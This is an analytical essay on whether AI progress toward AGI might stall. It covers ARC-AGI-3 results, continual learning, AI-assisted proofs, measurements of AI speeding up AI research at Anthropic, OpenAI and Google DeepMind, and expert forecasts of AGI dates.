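Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and he thought current methods lacked the ability to adapt quickly. On this view, a language model mostly retrieves and recombines patterns from its training, so it can fail at a simple puzzle of a new kind. In a 2024 interview, he said OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He complained that language models had drawn money and attention away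 from other ideas.

Researchers built the ARC-AGI tests to expose this weakness, and AI has now largely overcome it on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winning entry solved 91.25 percent of the private puzzles, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests something closer to real learning. It puts a system into a small turn-based game without instructions. The system must explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan its moves. People can solve all the games. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) and Faisal.

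| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, only the notes a model saves carry over between moves. OpenAI's setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

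The conclusion of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) seems too harsh. A harness is the software around a model. A person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and neither setup includes any information about the games. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, while the other is a better guide to what a complete system can do.

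ARC Prize reported at launch that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels, although Constantin notes that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics. Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium effort for about $48,000 and 62.7 percent at maximum effort for about $26,000. The maximum-effort run cost less because Astra needed fewer moves when it thought longer.

This kind of learning also doesn't require a giant data center. Frieder's agents scored 75.56 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in nine hours, using a downloadable model on a single graphics card with no internet access. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games. The agents tried a few actions at a time and wrote down which rules they had confirmed or ruled out.

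After this, it would be hard to argue that current methods cannot learn a simple new task quickly. According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet says progress has been twice as fast as he predicted, and he now expects AGI sooner than he did before.

His original argument still partly holds, because his measure divides by all the experience a system has had. Astra learns a game in fewer moves than a person, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. An employer wouldn't care about that, since the developer has already paid for the training. The games are also small, and a narrow system can do surprisingly well on some of these tests. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard after training from scratch.

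### Learning that lasts

A model loses what it learns in a game when the game ends, unless somebody saves it. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, observes that Astra discards the notation it invents after using it, instead of building on it in later tasks. A person who invented a good shorthand for one puzzle would use it on the next.

Patel thinks continual learning is the ability AI most needs for real jobs. The obvious solution is to keep training the model while it works, but new training changes the same weights that store old skills. A network that learns a second task can lose much of its ability at the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but it adds to the amount of training required. Gradient-based training also tends to need many examples, and a client is unlikely to give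 a model a thousand corrections to teach it what an apprentice could learn from ten.

Developers mostly work around the problem with notes and long inputs. Frieder's agents keep files of reusable scripts that remain available when the model's input fills up. This approach works well for anything people can put into words, such as a client's dislike of slow zooms, but less well for skills that come from practice, such as a film editor's sense of when to cut. Notes also become harder to use as they accumulate. After a year on a project, an employee knows thousands of connected facts and recalls the right one without searching. An agent has to find the relevant note, realise that it matters, and connect it with others it may not have opened.

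There is no known reason why models couldn't learn lasting skills on the job. They already learn such skills during training, and a company could in principle retrain a copy for each customer every night. But that copy would fall behind whenever the company released a better base model, and the new model would have to learn the job again. So far it has been more profitable to release a new general model every few weeks or months. If the general models stopped improving, companies would have much more reason to work on this problem.

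Continual learning is currently the strongest candidate for something that general intelligence needs and current methods lack. Most jobs require it, current models' weakness at it shows up in practice, and no recent result has removed that weakness. But this evidence supports only the claim that continual learning is an unsolved engineering problem, and engineers have had just a few years to work on it with models good enough to be worth teaching.

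### Work that no computer can grade

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can tell good answers from bad ones. Some sceptics doubted it could add much even then. In *Will Scaling Work?*, which Patel wrote in 2023 as a debate, the sceptic says reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has, but that nobody has shown it can "increase the model's underlying abilities". Reasoning models have since made this view very hard to believe, at least for mathematics and programming.

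A more careful version of the doubt remained. On this view, reinforcement learning makes models reliable at the kinds of task they practise on, but they fail outside that range. Training would still improve their performance on other tasks, but only to a limited extent.

The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the claim about unfamiliar tasks, since the games were new to the models. They provide little evidence about ungraded work, because a game has a clear end and the player can see whether it has won. The same is true of mathematics and most of what METR measures. Nearly all the impressive results of 2026 come from fields where answers can be checked reliably, as both sides would have expected. Marcus, too, expects Astra to do best where a computer can verify the answer.

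Developers can use another model as the judge of an essay or a business plan, and judging is often easier than writing. The danger is that the model learns what impresses the judge. If the judge favours confident prose with many citations, training will produce confident prose with many citations, whether or not the plan is any good. Human experts make better judges but are slow and expensive. (How far this limits AI research itself is a separate matter, since much of that work produces a number at the end.)

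AI models have improved somewhat on METR's tasks that require judgment, though from a very low level, which suggests that skills transfer to some extent. Their uneven results in ordinary work suggest that skills transfer less than one would hope. This is probably the question where more evidence would help most, but that evidence is hard to collect for the same reason that the skill is hard to train.

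### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is the hardest test of the claim that AI only rearranges what people already know. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and 706 significant results at once in October.

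The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow of fluid always stays smooth. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, explains that it does not, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, because a quantity in the equations can become infinite in a finite time. The 166-page solution cost OpenAI at least about $15 million in compute and built on an approach that two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed in recent years. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result.

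On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given number. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and several independent checkers had confirmed it by the next day.

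These results refute some earlier expectations outright, including most experts' view in February that AI could not solve problems requiring novel insight. Williams recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year. (Something with a 10 percent chance does happen one time in ten, so this last forecast was not necessarily a bad one.)

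The proof is also relevant to LeCun's argument that errors compound with every token a model writes, so a long enough answer should almost always go wrong. If each line of a 17-million-line proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in 24 million. The model can avoid this problem because Lean catches its mistakes and it can try again. This is another reason to be careful about extending the result to work without a checker.

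People also did part of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the work, first in an easier setting and then in one where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made an essential suggestion near the end. Williams adds that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which others are still examining. So people may have been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI.

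Aaronson has lost patience with people who always find a reason to discount AI's latest achievement. He thinks the singularity, a runaway transformation driven by AI, has already begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloads his own dishwasher. His complaint is fair to people who said AI would never do original mathematics, but less fair to those who said it would never learn a job the way a new employee does, because the proofs aren't evidence about that. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

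### Good questions and new concepts

Proving a theorem and choosing what to prove are different skills. Ord points out in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026) that there are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe. A machine that tried these statements in turn would not reach an interesting one before the stars burned out, even if it could prove any true statement in a microsecond. A second machine that rated each statement for interest would not help, because there would still be too many to go through. Mathematicians somehow find the good questions without having to consider all the others.

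Ord gives a rough measure of how much asking the right question contributes to a discovery. Suppose a theorem takes 200 bits of information to write down. The yes-or-no question "is this true?" already contains 199 of them, and the answer supplies only one. By this count, Riemann did much of the work in 1859 by stating his hypothesis. The count ignores how hard it is to find the answer, so it doesn't make the proof trivial.

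Ord places inventing whole fields above asking questions. The ancient Greeks could have invented probability theory, and Euclid could have learned the basic idea of fractals or four-dimensional space in an afternoon, but nobody thought of these things for two thousand years. Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can do such work. Nobody has a good test for the quality of mathematical questions, so developers also have no good reward for training AI to ask them well.

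Ord published the essay in August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. Neither result changes much, since people had posed both problems and Alpöge chose the direction of the search. But the Riemann proof may contain something new. Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. Nobody can yet say whether this proof contains either. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

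The worry extends beyond mathematics. A model trained on human writing starts with concepts people already have, such as "gene" or "inflation". It can combine them in ways nobody has tried, but pretraining does little to encourage concepts that are absent from the text, because they would rarely help predict it. Reinforcement learning could encourage a new concept if it made some task easier. Astra's shorthand is a modest example, although it described familiar things such as lengths and directions. ARC Prize is developing a fourth test, meant to measure invention, for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will require new ideas, not just applications of known ones.

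A system that did everything a competent adult does would meet most definitions of AGI even if it failed such a test, since hardly any people have founded a field of mathematics. Failing would matter more to anyone who hopes AI will make discoveries of a kind people have not made.

### Language models may level off without AI levelling off

AI might not stall even if one of these arguments is right about language models. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes says that large language models will fall short of AI that transforms the world, but that such AI is coming anyway and will be dangerous. He expects it to use different algorithms, probably closer to the brain's. He doesn't say publicly what he thinks language models lack, because a correct explanation might help someone build the missing part. Readers therefore can't judge his reasons,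 but his two claims are consistent.

In June 2026 Byrnes added that he regretted the word "plateau". He now says that language models may or may not keep improving at some things but will always be bad at certain others that matter a great deal. Chess engines, for example, keep improving, and each version of Stockfish easily beats the last, but none will ever do anything except play chess. On a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, their scores would level off at 50 percent even as their chess kept improving. On this account, record results in mathematics are not evidence against his view.

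A reader's comment on his post separates three claims that are easily confused. The first is that a larger copy of the current model will never become AGI. The second is that a transformer trained to predict language never will, though one trained on other data or for other goals might. The third is that a language model built on the transformer never will, though one with some other design or training process might. Companies change their methods all the time, so a limit on the current model need not delay them. None of the three claims rules out every possible language model, and a claim that did would be much harder to defend.

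Other sceptics have combined the same two beliefs. One pessimistic forecast, widely discussed in early 2025, was that reinforcement learning would produce reliable tools for fixed kinds of task and little else. Its author still expected AGI, probably in the 2030s, after a breakthrough that might be a small change to existing models or something completely different. The author also predicted that models would need steeply growing compute to handle slightly longer tasks. Compute has grown since then, but time horizons have gone from under an hour to about a working week, so the prediction was clearly wrong to expect only slightly longer tasks.

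In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander tries to estimate how long a breakthrough might take. He sorts sceptics by how far back they think the field went wrong. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace language models, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Language models and the transformer date from 2017, and modern deep learning from about 2010. Lindy's Law, which he also applied to the scaling trend, then gives an even chance of an advance as important as the first within nine years, and of one as important as the second within sixteen. The chance reaches 25 percent after a third of that time, or about three and five years respectively. Even someone who is sure that language models are a dead end should therefore think that AGI by the early 2030s is quite possible.

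Lindy's Law is a rough guide at best. It estimates how soon some advance of a given size will arrive, but the next one might not supply what is missing. AGI might also need two or three such advances. If it needs both continual learning and better judgment in ungraded work, and these turn out to be separate problems, Alexander's figures are too optimistic.

Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on Lindy's Law. While scaling works, AI companies have little reason to gamble on a replacement. If it stopped working, they would try every existing proposal and could immediately give the best one enormous amounts of compute. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but most of that time went into scaling up, which nobody would have to repeat. Byrnes thinks that with better algorithms, the scale of GPT-4 or much less would be enough. If so, the shortages of chips and power that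 threaten language models after 2030 would hardly affect their successor.

Progress may not need any single identifiable breakthrough. In *From AGI to ASI*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up, and less to rare inventions like the transformer. They think progress could continue without a major obstacle until at least the end of the decade, but also that the current paradigm could reach its natural limits by then.

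A missing ingredient would stall progress for decades only if companies failed to find it for that long. Neural networks, which took fifty years to succeed, are a precedent, but for much of that time researchers had roughly the right idea and computers too slow to show it. If a good idea were published today, the chips to test it would already be installed, and several rich companies would compete to try it. The strongest remaining argument for a long stall is that nobody has had the missing idea yet, and that the AI systems now helping to look for it are also bad at coming up with such ideas.

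## Whether AI that does AI research would prevent a stall

A narrow AI system could help find what AI still needs to become general. AI research is one narrow job, and much of it consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A system that did this job well could look for a way to make models learn from experience, even if it could not edit a video or plan a wedding. Such automated AI research is therefore the most direct answer to the worry that progress will stall because a key idea is missing.

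AI that does AI research might also cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, arguing that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. But a much smaller effect would be enough to prevent a stall.

### Mathematics as a preview

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) treats AI's recent progress in mathematics as a preview of its progress in AI research. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

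Most of this progress has come in proofs and counterexamples, which a computer can check. Patel accepts Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or found new fields, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Patel also thinks these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so settling a thousand random conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new concepts. But an AI company can use a training recipe that produces a better model without knowing why it works, so trying a thousand recipes could be very valuable.

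Patel's example is the transformer. Before 2017, many researchers had already seen that attention could spread training over more chips and carry information across long passages. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Combining published ideas takes wide reading and persistence, and current models have plenty of both. But the example benefits from hindsight, because researchers in 2015 had many other combinations to try, and most would have failed.

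Patel concludes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In a follow-up, Patel predicts that such systems would make as much progress in one year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took a little over six years. That would be a sixfold speed-up. AI systems that are not themselves general would then have built general ones.

### Choosing what to measure

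Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that somebody has to define a measure before an AI can improve on it. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals, such as "learns on the job", into tests that a computer can score and the model can't cheat on.

Patel replies that good measures already exist. Researchers can measure a model's loss on text it has not seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. They could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see how quickly it worked out general relativity. Patel also says that improvements in learning methods tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, but both proved useful far more widely. Patel says machine-learning researchers can make the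 kinds of improvements in data seen so far without being experts in anything else.

The reply's point about methods spreading is more convincing than its measures. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, although o3 was far more capable. The best models have nearly mastered the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 but still can't do Patel's video editing, so learning a small game quickly is evidently a poor measure of the ability to learn a job. A direct test would be to have a model work for six months and measure how much it improved, but no company can run that test thousands of times a week. Researchers need a faster substitute, and picking one takes the kind of judgment Wu has in mind.

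However, people could supply that judgment. They could spend a few months designing a good test of on-the-job learning and then set agents to work on it. The need for human judgment would then limit how fast AI improves, but it would not stop the improvement.

### How strong the feedback loop has to be

A simple model shows what separates a useful feedback loop from an explosive one. Suppose human researchers and extra chips raise AI's ability by one unit, which might be one doubling of effective compute. The improved AI does better research and raises ability by a further g units. That gain leads to another g × g units, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is:

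1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

| Strength of the loop (g) | Total gain from one unit of outside progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

When g is below 1, the loop multiplies progress from other sources but fades once that progress stops. At exactly 1, each round adds as much as the one before, so progress continues without outside help. Above 1, each round adds more than the last. In practice, g would rise as AI took over more of the research and fall as the easy improvements ran out.

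Patel's sixfold speed-up would need a g of about 0.83. Superintelligence by 2030 therefore doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, provided people and new chips keep contributing at the old rate.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Since the threshold is 1, g is between about 0.1 and 0.2 on this estimate, and AI's help adds only 11 to 25 percent to progress from other sources. The conversion is approximate because it assumes the same g in every round. Naam argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that even keeping that pace may require better AI. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

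How long each round takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that ability can approach infinity at a particular date only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first round took six months and each later round took half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds would fit into a year. But if every round needed a three-month training run, a g of 2 would produce gains that doubled every three months, so ability would grow extremely fast but never become infinite.

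### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI currently speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not otherwise pay it.

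METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 probably exaggerates the acceleration.

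METR roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was then adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

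Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the published models alone could also fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models Anthropic hasn't released. But METR was not looking for an acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial one, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

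Anthropic's own public account in August was more cautious, reporting a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

METR's central figures imply a stronger loop than Naam's. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI supplies 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38 percent of current progress. In a loop that has settled, that share equals g, so g would be 0.38, which is two to four times Naam's estimate but still well below 1. With the lower figure of 1.4, g is about 0.23, close to the top of Naam's range.

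This calculation can't rule out an explosion, because even a runaway loop would give a value below 1 if measured in its first year. A steadily rising share would be a better warning sign. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

### How much faster the researchers must be

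Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Some progress comes from larger training runs, and better research does not make those runs larger. If research and extra compute each supplied half of all progress, research would have to contribute three times as much to double the total. Research itself depends on both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is fixed, tripling research output takes nine times the labor. After allowing for easy ideas running out faster, Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress.

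Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold productivity gain, but such reports deserve little weight. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Redwood Research had considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

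A tenfold gain also leaves little room for work that AI doesn't speed up. If a tenth of a researcher's job still takes as long as it used to, the whole job can get at most ten times faster, and only if AI does the rest instantly. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where reviewing code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. Any of three things would resolve the conflict between that bottleneck and a tenfold gain. Anthropic may have since removed most such bottlenecks, the doubling METR measured may have causes that Cotra's calculation leaves out, or the speed-up may be smaller than METR's central estimate.

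### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of how much of its research AI performs. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude examined how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, but it did none of the work with full autonomy.

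This index measures who does the work, not how fast models improve. If Claude completed its 26 percent instantly and the other tasks took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Another weakness is that Claude grades its own contribution. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which research at Anthropic is close to fully automated by the end of 2027. But the remaining tasks may well be harder than the ones Claude leads now, and a share that can't exceed 100 percent must eventually level off.

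OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' use of agents. By mid-August the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, according to Fortune (2026). Patel reports that the heaviest-using tenth went from around $1,000 a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, measures the trend at the prices OpenAI charges customers. This growth can't last long, because after another twelve monthly doublings each of those heavy users would be consuming about $29 million of computing a day.

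Spending on agents is a poor measure of what they accomplish. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that this meant agents that could handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported more uneven results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working on their own completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Agents can succeed at well-defined tasks that take days and still often fail at ordinary short ones, because much of a researcher's day consists of poorly defined tasks.

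Google DeepMind's evidence seems to point the other way. The company's October report said AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

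In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. The remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the same rate, in which case AI would be a major factor in progress without making it faster. More frequent releases don't prove faster progress either, since a company can divide the same improvement among more models.

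The difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be partly real. Agents may be more useful in Anthropic's research, or Anthropic may have had more catching up to do. Differences in measurement probably explain some of it too, because each company uses its own index and METR's estimate for Anthropic varies almost threefold with the method of analysis. METR's study deserves more weight than the companies' self-reports because outsiders carried it out, but it covers only one company for one year. Other developers' progress is a useful check, and the figure of 1.4 suggests that the industry overall has sped up less than Anthropic.

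### Fixed compute and harder ideas

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two people disagree about the chance of a runaway loop within three years. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at 10 to 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, puts it above 50 percent.

Erdil and Kokotajlo both take automated AI research seriously, but they disagree about a "software-only singularity", in which AI finds ever better ways to use a roughly fixed supply of chips and human-made data. For this to happen, AI-driven research would have to improve efficiency tenfold many times before the gains ran out, perhaps delivering ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence that the gains would last that long is too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not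 that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

Fixed compute limits how fast AI can do AI research because this research, unlike mathematics, needs experiments. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and they generated 130 billion tokens. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, says that many agents working in parallel are less efficient than one that thinks for longer, but they get results sooner. If 10,000 agents each proposed a new training method, and each test occupied 1 percent of a company's research chips for a day, the tests would take 100 days, however quickly the agents came up with the ideas. The agents also run on chips that the company could have used for tests.

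On the other hand, better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and a good researcher can learn a lot from small experiments. If AI became good at predicting which of the 10,000 methods would work, the company might need to test only a hundred. But some methods that help small models don't help large ones, so companies will still need some tests at full scale.

Limited compute for experiments can determine whether the loop runs away. With a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. The loop runs away if g, the number of further doublings in efficiency that come from doubling the researchers, is above 1. Suppose that doubling both researchers and experimental compute would produce 1.5 doublings. If the two inputs matter equally, doubling the researchers alone produces only 0.75. Nobody knows the true value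 of g well enough to say whether it is above or below 1. *The AI explosion might never happen* summarizes an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which the loop could also either die out or run away. Davidson estimated that it would take 2.9 years to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of mental tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with an 80 percent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

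Ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress. Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies kept hiring more researchers. AI agents could expand the research workforce much faster than hiring ever did, but the workforce would have to keep growing just to maintain the pace. Cotra calculates that even holding progress at twice its former rate requires an ever larger boost from AI, because the number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate.

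Cotra also finds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Extrapolating from one company's speed-up over a single year is risky, for the same reasons that it is hard to find the top of an S-curve from its early part. But METR looked for bottlenecks and found none likely to take effect in the next year, so it would be equally rash to assume that bottlenecks are already limiting the acceleration.

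### A weak loop can prevent a stall

AI that does AI research could keep AI improving if compute becomes scarce around 2030, even if the feedback loop never runs away. In the pessimistic case worked out earlier, growth in compute and improvement in algorithms both slow, and progress falls to about 31 percent of its former speed. AI's help would raise that to about 39 percent if g is 0.2, Naam's upper value, and to about half if g is 0.38, the value from METR's central figures. A g of 0.69 would restore the former speed, though a loop of that strength would still die out on its own.

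If the loop's strength is below 1, it multiplies outside progress but can't sustain progress without it. If investors withdrew, companies stopped adding chips and human researchers ran out of ideas, the loop would produce a last burst of improvement, and then progress would stop.

But a missing ingredient may not behave like a steady trend, because it has to be found only once. If general AI needs one good method for continual learning, AI agents that made the search three times as fast would turn a thirty-year delay into a ten-year one, whether or not the discovery then set off an intelligence explosion. Even Erdil, who doubts that such an explosion will happen soon, has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

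It is uncertain how much agents can speed up the search for a new approach. They are best at improving a score that someone has already defined, and companies will point them at whatever pays soonest. If current methods have a ceiling, agents that refine those methods will reach it earlier, and progress might flatten in 2029 instead of 2035. Companies would then have many capable research agents and no better use for them than looking for a different approach. That search could still fail for decades if the missing idea needed a kind of insight that neither people nor agents could supply, or if each serious test of a candidate took months on a company's largest cluster.

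## What researchers and forecasters expect, and how their past forecasts did

Forecasters seldom estimate the chance of a delay that long. Most give a date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of existing. A late date can reflect slow, steady progress, though readers often take it as a prediction that progress will stall.

### Forecast dates and the chance of a stall

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, publishes enough detail to show the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, surveys the panel about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first results, from 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

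The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the chance without the "if". (This is approximate, because the figures are medians of many people's answers.)

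| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's 2050 date for AGI depends on an important condition, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

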